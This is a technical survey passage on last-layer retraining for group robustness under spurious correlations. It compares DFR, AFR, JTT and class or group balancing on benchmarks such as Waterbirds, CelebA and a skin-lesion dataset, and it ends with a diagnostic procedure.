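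When group labels were available for both training and validation data, re-balancing the whole network did better than refitting the last layer. Group-balanced sampling averaged 69.8 percent, re-weighting by group 70.8 and group DRO 69.6, compared with 62.0 for ordinary training. DFR's scores on the 12 datasets average 67.8. Much of the gap comes from NICO++, a set of photographs with 60 classes in six contexts, where DFR scored 23.7 percent against about 40 for the other methods. That dataset has only about 25 validation images per group, and DFR must fit a 60-output layer to them. Without NICO++, re-weighting by group still leads DFR by 1.6 points. All of these scores are optimistic because Yang and colleagues chose the settings in this comparison by test accuracy. But they contain no evidence that balancing the whole network weakens the features enough to cancel its benefits.

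In the same setting on CheXpert, the rare class is patients whose X-rays show no abnormality, about a tenth of the total. Balancing the last layer with cRT raised worst-group accuracy from 50.2 to 74.6 percent, while the area under the ROC curve rose only from 84.8 to 85.8. The ranking of patients by score therefore hardly changed, and nearly all of the gain came from moving the decision boundary. This move also made the classifier label more ill patients as healthy. Among patients it classified as healthy, the share who really were fell from 37.6 to 28.4 percent.

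## Ablations of last-layer retraining: what makes it work and when it fails

In 2023, researchers reported gains from refitting the last layer on held-out sets whose groups were as unequal as those in the training data. If that is right, the equal groups in DFR's held-out set cannot be the only reason refitting works.

### Gains from a held-out set with unequal groups

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tried a version of DFR that needs only class labels. They train a network, discard its last layer and fit a new one on held-out data, drawing every class equally often. This class-balanced refitting resembles cRT, except that the backbone has never seen the images. They compared it with class-balanced training of the whole network on the training and held-out data together, and with their own version of DFR.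 The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, classes balanced | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer refitted, classes balanced | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer refitted, groups balanced (DFR) | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Averaged over the four datasets, class-balanced refitting reached 94 percent of DFR's worst-group accuracy. Refitting without class balancing reached 76 percent.

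In another experiment, they split the training data at random, trained the network on one part and retrained its last layer on the other. Both parts had the same group imbalance, yet worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on all the data. They called this a "free lunch" and did not explain it.

### Neural collapse and the margin

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, set out to explain why last-layer retraining works. They started from neural collapse, in which the feature vectors of a class's training images become nearly identical to the class average late in training. Majority groups dominate that average, so in Waterbirds the last layer would learn to recognize the average waterbird, which would be a bird on water. The features of held-out images would not collapse, because the network has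 not trained on those images. Gradient descent on these features would then move the new layer towards the maximum-margin boundary, which under some conditions has the best worst-group accuracy.

They measured collapse with

NC₁ = (1/C) × trace(Σ_within × Σ_between⁺)

where C is the number of classes, Σ_within is the covariance of the features around their class averages, Σ_between is the covariance of the class averages, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. Complete collapse would bring NC₁ to zero. Instead it fell in the first few epochs and then levelled off on all four datasets, even when training lasted more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out images stayed within a factor of ten of each other.

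A weakness of this test is that Hill and colleagues appear to have measured the features before the network averages them over image positions. Their ResNet-50 feature vectors had 100,352 entries, which equals 2,048 channels at 49 positions. The last layer receives only the averages, which could collapse even if the full set does not.

The evidence against the margin explanation is stronger. Without a penalty on large weights, the refitted layer approaches the maximum-margin boundary at a worst-case rate of log log t / log t after t steps. This quantity falls only from 0.28 to 0.19 between a thousand steps and a million. In the experiments, the layer was still far from the maximum-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps.

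Hill and colleagues also compared each group's smallest margin with its test accuracy. The correlations were below 0.3 on Waterbirds, between −0.14 and 0.06 on CivilComments, and at most 0.53 on the other two datasets. These results are weaker evidence because they come from three random seeds and the margin includes only examples that the layer classifies correctly.

### Changing the balance in both stages

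After rejecting both ideas, Hill and colleagues tested group balance directly. Within each class, they discarded images until the minority group was 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 times the size of the majority group. They varied this ratio separately in the training set and the held-out set, keeping the amount of data constant and the classes equal in size. To make the comparison fair, they also trained the ordinary network on the held-out images. On Waterbirds, they compared ordinary training on all the data with ordinary training on 80 percent of it followed by refitting the last layer on the other 20 percent.

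Refitting the last layer clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set had the better group balance. When its balance was worse, refitting lowered worst-group accuracy. A network refitted at a given ratio scored about the same as one trained entirely at that ratio. The correlation between the two methods' scores averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and 0.997 on CivilComments, but 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where one ratio gave only 0.35. Correlation doesn't measure how close the scores are, so the comparison of accuracies matters more here.

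MultiNLI was an exception to the rule that more balance is better, as its worst-group accuracy fell when the held-out groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues cite another 2025 study, which found that the best mix for this dataset gives the majority groups more than an equal share. DFR still improves on ordinary training on MultiNLI, so balancing the groups helps there, but only up to a point.

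They then returned to the original datasets, without adjusting the groups. When neither stage balanced the classes, refitting did no better than ordinary training on any of the four. They attributed the 2023 gains to two details of those experiments. On CelebA and CivilComments, the comparison network had trained for a long time with repeated rare-class examples, which lowers worst-group accuracy and leaves refitting more room to improve it. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, where balancing the classes also balances the groups.

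Class balancing can improve group balance even without group labels. In CelebA, blond men make up 0.9 percent of the training images and blond people 15 percent. Making the classes equal raises the share of blond men to about 3 percent. That is still far below the 25 percent in a group-balanced set, which is consistent with the 13-point gap between class-balanced refitting and DFR on this dataset. On MultiNLI, the classes are already equal, so class balancing changes nothing, and ordinary training beat every version of class-balanced refitting.

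### Hard-example weights for the last layer alone

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the method in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, moves closer to group balance without group labels by emphasizing hard examples. Unlike JTT and LfF, it leaves the backbone alone. A network trains normally on 80 percent of the training data until it has fitted nearly every image. It then classifies the other 20 percent. Let p_i be the probability it gives to the correct label of held-out image i. That image's weight is

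μ_i = β(y_i) × e^(−γ p_i) / Σ_j β(y_j) × e^(−γ p_j)

where β(y) is 1 divided by the number of held-out images in class y, and γ sets how strongly the method favours hard images. The last layer then trains on the weighted loss plus a penalty

λ × ‖φ − φ₀‖²

which keeps its new weights φ near the original weights φ₀.

With γ = 4.4, an image with p = 0.01 counts 75 times as much as one of the same class with p = 0.99. On Waterbirds, this weighting gave 23 percent of the total weight to landbirds on land, 15 percent to landbirds on water, and 31 percent to each group of waterbirds. Waterbirds therefore outweighed landbirds slightly on land backgrounds and 2 to 1 on water. JTT produces a similar mix but has to stop training its first network at the right epoch. AFR can use a fully trained network, because even that network makes mistakes on images it has not seen.

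AFR's worst-group accuracy was 90.4 percent on Waterbirds, 82.0 on CelebA, 73.4 on MultiNLI and 68.7 on CivilComments. It beat JTT's published results on the first three by 3.7, 0.9 and 0.8 points and trailed by 0.6 on CivilComments. AFR added about 6 percent to ordinary training time, while JTT added 205 percent.

AFR and JTT nearly tie, which suggests that repeating hard examples does not improve the features much. JTT's second network learns its features from the re-sampled images, while AFR uses features from ordinary training, so JTT should have been ahead if the repetition helped much. This is not a clean ablation, because the two methods differ in other ways, including AFR's class weights.

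The method has a limit that better tuning cannot remove. On CelebA, the ordinary network does worst on blond men and next worst on blond women, a group 14 times as large. A small γ gives blond men too little weight, and a large γ gives blond women so much that accuracy falls on people who are not blond. Refitting on the same images with weights that made all four groups equal reached 86 percent. The AFR researchers also trained a neural network to turn the predictions and class labels into balanced weights, but it failed too, evidently because predictions and labels do not identify the groups on CelebA.

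In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues chose hard examples differently, by comparing the finished network with a version saved early in training. They adjusted the last layer on the held-out images where the two disagreed. This reached 83.9 percent on CelebA, 10 points above class-balanced refitting, and needed class labels for less than 3 percent of the held-out images.

### Why a refit avoids the collapse

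In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues saw a collapse on CelebA and CivilComments when they balanced classes. Hill and colleagues saw the same collapse when they balanced groups while training whole networks, and group weights also caused a collapse on MultiNLI. A class-balanced refit of the last layer repaired much of the damage. On CelebA, a network trained with class weights did very poorly, but refitting its last layer brought it within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network.

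Hill and colleagues attribute this to the frozen features. A linear layer can only change how much each existing feature counts, whereas a whole network can change its features until it recognizes each repeated image of a blond man individually.

Slow convergence to the maximum-margin boundary probably helps as well. A refitted last layer stops training long before it reaches that boundary, so importance weights keep the effect that Byrd and Lipton saw fade when training whole networks.

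Refitting the last layer is less fragile than training the whole network, but it still depends on the balancing method. On CelebA, refits that discarded images until the groups were equal in size consistently beat refits that repeated or up-weighted the smaller groups.

Some of the difficulty of classifying minority groups also lies in the features, which retraining the last layer does not change. After class-balanced fine-tuning, LaBonte and colleagues computed the covariance of each group's features and compared the largest eigenvalues, which measure how widely a group spreads along its most variable direction. Within a class, the minority group's largest eigenvalue was at least as large as the majority group's in all but one run. A more widely spread group is harder to separate with a linear boundary, but they present the difference in spread only as a possible cause of the accuracy gaps.

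### Choosing the loss weights

The best weight for a rare class, by the formula from Stromberg and colleagues, depends on d/n, the number of features per refitting image. In practice, the hard part is deciding what d should be. Their ResNet-34 has 512 features, but most of these vary little or vary together. They therefore counted the principal components (the directions along which the features vary most) that capture 99 percent of the variance. There were 3 for a CelebA task of recognizing straight hair, and 2 for telling trucks from airplanes in CIFAR-10. The table applies their formula with these values:

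| Task | Share of rare class | Refitting images | Ratio of class sizes | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight hair | 21% | 20 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Straight hair | 21% | 1,000 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Airplanes | 9% | 20 | 10.1 | 21.5 |
| Airplanes | 9% | 90 | 10.1 | 11.4 |

With d = 512, the formula would give no answer for the hair task with fewer than about 1,220 images.

With 20 images, the corrected weight gave a much lower error on the worse class of the hair task than weighting by the ratio of class sizes did. It also came close to the best weight on CIFAR-10, but the results were noisy, and 20 images from that dataset include only one or two airplanes. With 1,000 images of faces, neither weight was the best, and Stromberg and colleagues suspect that a small difference between the validation and test images is the reason.

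The theory assumes a classifier trained with a squared-error loss on two classes whose features have the same spread in every direction, and it does not include spurious features. Unequal spread may partly explain why discarding images did better than weighting for the groups in CelebA, where the theory would favour weighting.

### Skin lesions with coloured patches

The benchmarks above share a convenient property: the core and spurious features are easy for a backbone to learn separately. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried DFR on a medical problem, telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, they pasted patches onto malignant images in the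 validation and test sets. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Group | Ordinary training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues measure a 21-point gain on the group that was worst at the start. But benign lesions without patches then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy as usually measured rose 13 points, to 77.7 percent.

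Before the refit, a patch made almost no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions, so the network's trouble with them looks more like class imbalance (the training set has 7.5 benign images for each malignant one). After the refit, accuracy on malignant lesions was 12.8 points higher with a patch than without, whereas a layer that ignored patches would have scored about the same on both. One possible cause is that the refitting data has pasted patches only on malignant images and real patches only on benign ones, so the new layer could have learned to tell the two kinds of patch apart.

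Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of the image activated individual features. Some features responded only to the patch, and DFR set their weights to zero. Others responded only to the lesion. A third kind responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present, and DFR kept some of these. The images were selected examples, and the researchers acknowledge that the heat maps may be inaccurate. They could not tell whether a better refitting method would have avoided the mixed features or whether the backbone had no cleaner ones.

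### When ordinary training learns the core feature

Two theoretical papers say when a backbone should learn the core feature despite a spurious one.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network on data with one core and one spurious feature. In one example, the core feature agrees with the label 75 percent of the time and the spurious feature 85 percent on average. They proved, for a network with linear activations, that ordinary training learns both features from the start, but learns the spurious one faster at every step if the spurious feature agrees with the label more often. Refitting the last layer can then work because the network has learned the core feature but underuses it.

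They also studied a penalty designed to favour features whose link with the label is the same in every training environment. Training with this penalty from scratch did not make the network learn new features. In their experiments on coloured digits, the final accuracy of several such methods depended heavily on how long ordinary training had run beforehand. Methods applied later are therefore still limited when ordinary training learns a core feature poorly.

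*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) also considers how hard each feature is to learn. Its inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In one set-up, the label is the product of 10 entries (the core feature), and the spurious feature is the product of 4 others, which is much easier to learn. Models learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or agreed with the label more often.

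A short calculation shows why. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share λ of the examples, and the network has learned only that feature. It gives the correct label a probability of λ when the feature agrees and 1 − λ when it does not. With the standard loss, an example's pull on the weights is proportional to 1 minus this probability, so the average pull is

λ × (1 − λ) + (1 − λ) × λ = 2λ(1 − λ)

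A network that has learned nothing gives every label a probability of 1/2 and has an average pull of 1/2. The spurious feature therefore multiplies the pull towards the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.19 when λ is 95 percent, as in Waterbirds, 0.04 at 99 percent and 0.02 at 99.5 percent.

The pattern matches Kirichenko and colleagues' results on coloured digits, where refitted accuracy dropped clearly only when the link was nearly perfect. The formula is too pessimistic at 100 percent. It predicts no pull towards shape there, but the refit still worked fairly well. A real network probably starts to learn shape before it has finished learning colour.

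With unlimited data, Qiu and colleagues' network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at λ = 99 percent. With limited data, slower learning led to worse results. Their theory suggests that a small network may never learn the core feature, because the neurons that learned the spurious feature keep encoding it.

Refitting worked by reducing the last-layer weights on those neurons, which were mostly separate from the ones that learned the core feature. The skin-lesion images show that this separation is not guaranteed, and Qiu and colleagues note that they assume two distinct features in their data.

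They also found that hard examples do not reliably identify the minority group when the spurious feature is about as difficult as the core feature, because the network learns both at once. In that case, methods such as JTT flagged the wrong images. The overlap between the flagged images and the true minority group (intersection over union) stayed below 0.5, and re-sampling the flagged images did not improve worst-group accuracy. AFR identifies hard examples with a fully trained network instead of an early one, so it does not need separate learning phases, but it still needs the network to do worse on the minority groups.

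Hard examples might also improve the features. Chen and colleagues propose repeatedly splitting the training data into images the network classifies correctly and images it misclassifies. The backbone is then trained to lower the largest loss on the misclassified images while keeping the loss low on the rest. They report better results on coloured digits and six real datasets when other robust methods start from these features. Keeping the correctly classified images in training may matter, because LfF did harm on unbiased data when it gave most images little weight.

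### A procedure with a check on the features

The following steps combine these results. Waterbirds supplies the numbers.

1. Train the whole network normally on about 80 percent of the training images, starting from a pretrained backbone if one is available. Don't repeat or re-weight any examples.

2. Keep the other 20 percent for the refit. For Waterbirds that is 959 images, of which only about 11 would be waterbirds on land. If a validation set has more images of the rare groups, use part of it for the refit and the rest for choosing settings.

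3. Choose the weights according to the available labels. With group labels, make the groups equal, either by discarding images or by weighting them, and try both. With class labels only, balance the classes and add AFR's hard-example weights. For plain class imbalance, start from the ratio of class sizes and try larger weights if the refitting set is small.

4. Freeze the backbone and fit the last layer, with a penalty on large weights or on changes from the original layer. Choose γ and the penalty by worst-group accuracy on separate images. AFR came close to its best result on Waterbirds with only five group-labelled images for this purpose. Without any group labels, use accuracy on the worst class. In LaBonte and colleagues' 2024 tests, this chose the same balancing method as worst-group accuracy on all three datasets.

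5. Fit one more last layer as a diagnostic, using equal groups, and measure its worst-group accuracy on images that neither stage has used. Repeat the fit with half as many images.

The last step needs some group labels, but it separates the possible causes of a low score:

| Original last layer | Diagnostic layer | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Last layer | Keep the refitted layer |
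| Low | Low, but clearly better with more images | Too few refitting images | More held-out images or a stronger penalty |
| Low | Low, and the same with more images | Features | Better pretraining, more varied images or longer training |
| Low | High, but predictions change when the background does | Features that mix core and spurious information | A different backbone, or images that break the link during training |

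The last row requires changing only the spurious feature in a set of test images, for example by pasting the same bird onto land and water backgrounds, and counting how often the prediction changes. Patches or backgrounds should be added in the same way to images of every class, to avoid the pasting problem in the skin-lesion data.

A low diagnostic score can also mean that the task is hard for any network, so it helps to run the same refit on a second backbone, as Kirichenko and colleagues did on Waterbirds with and without ImageNet pretraining. The same comparison between a re-balanced backbone and a copy trained with uniform sampling, using several random seeds, can show whether re-balancing has harmed the backbone.
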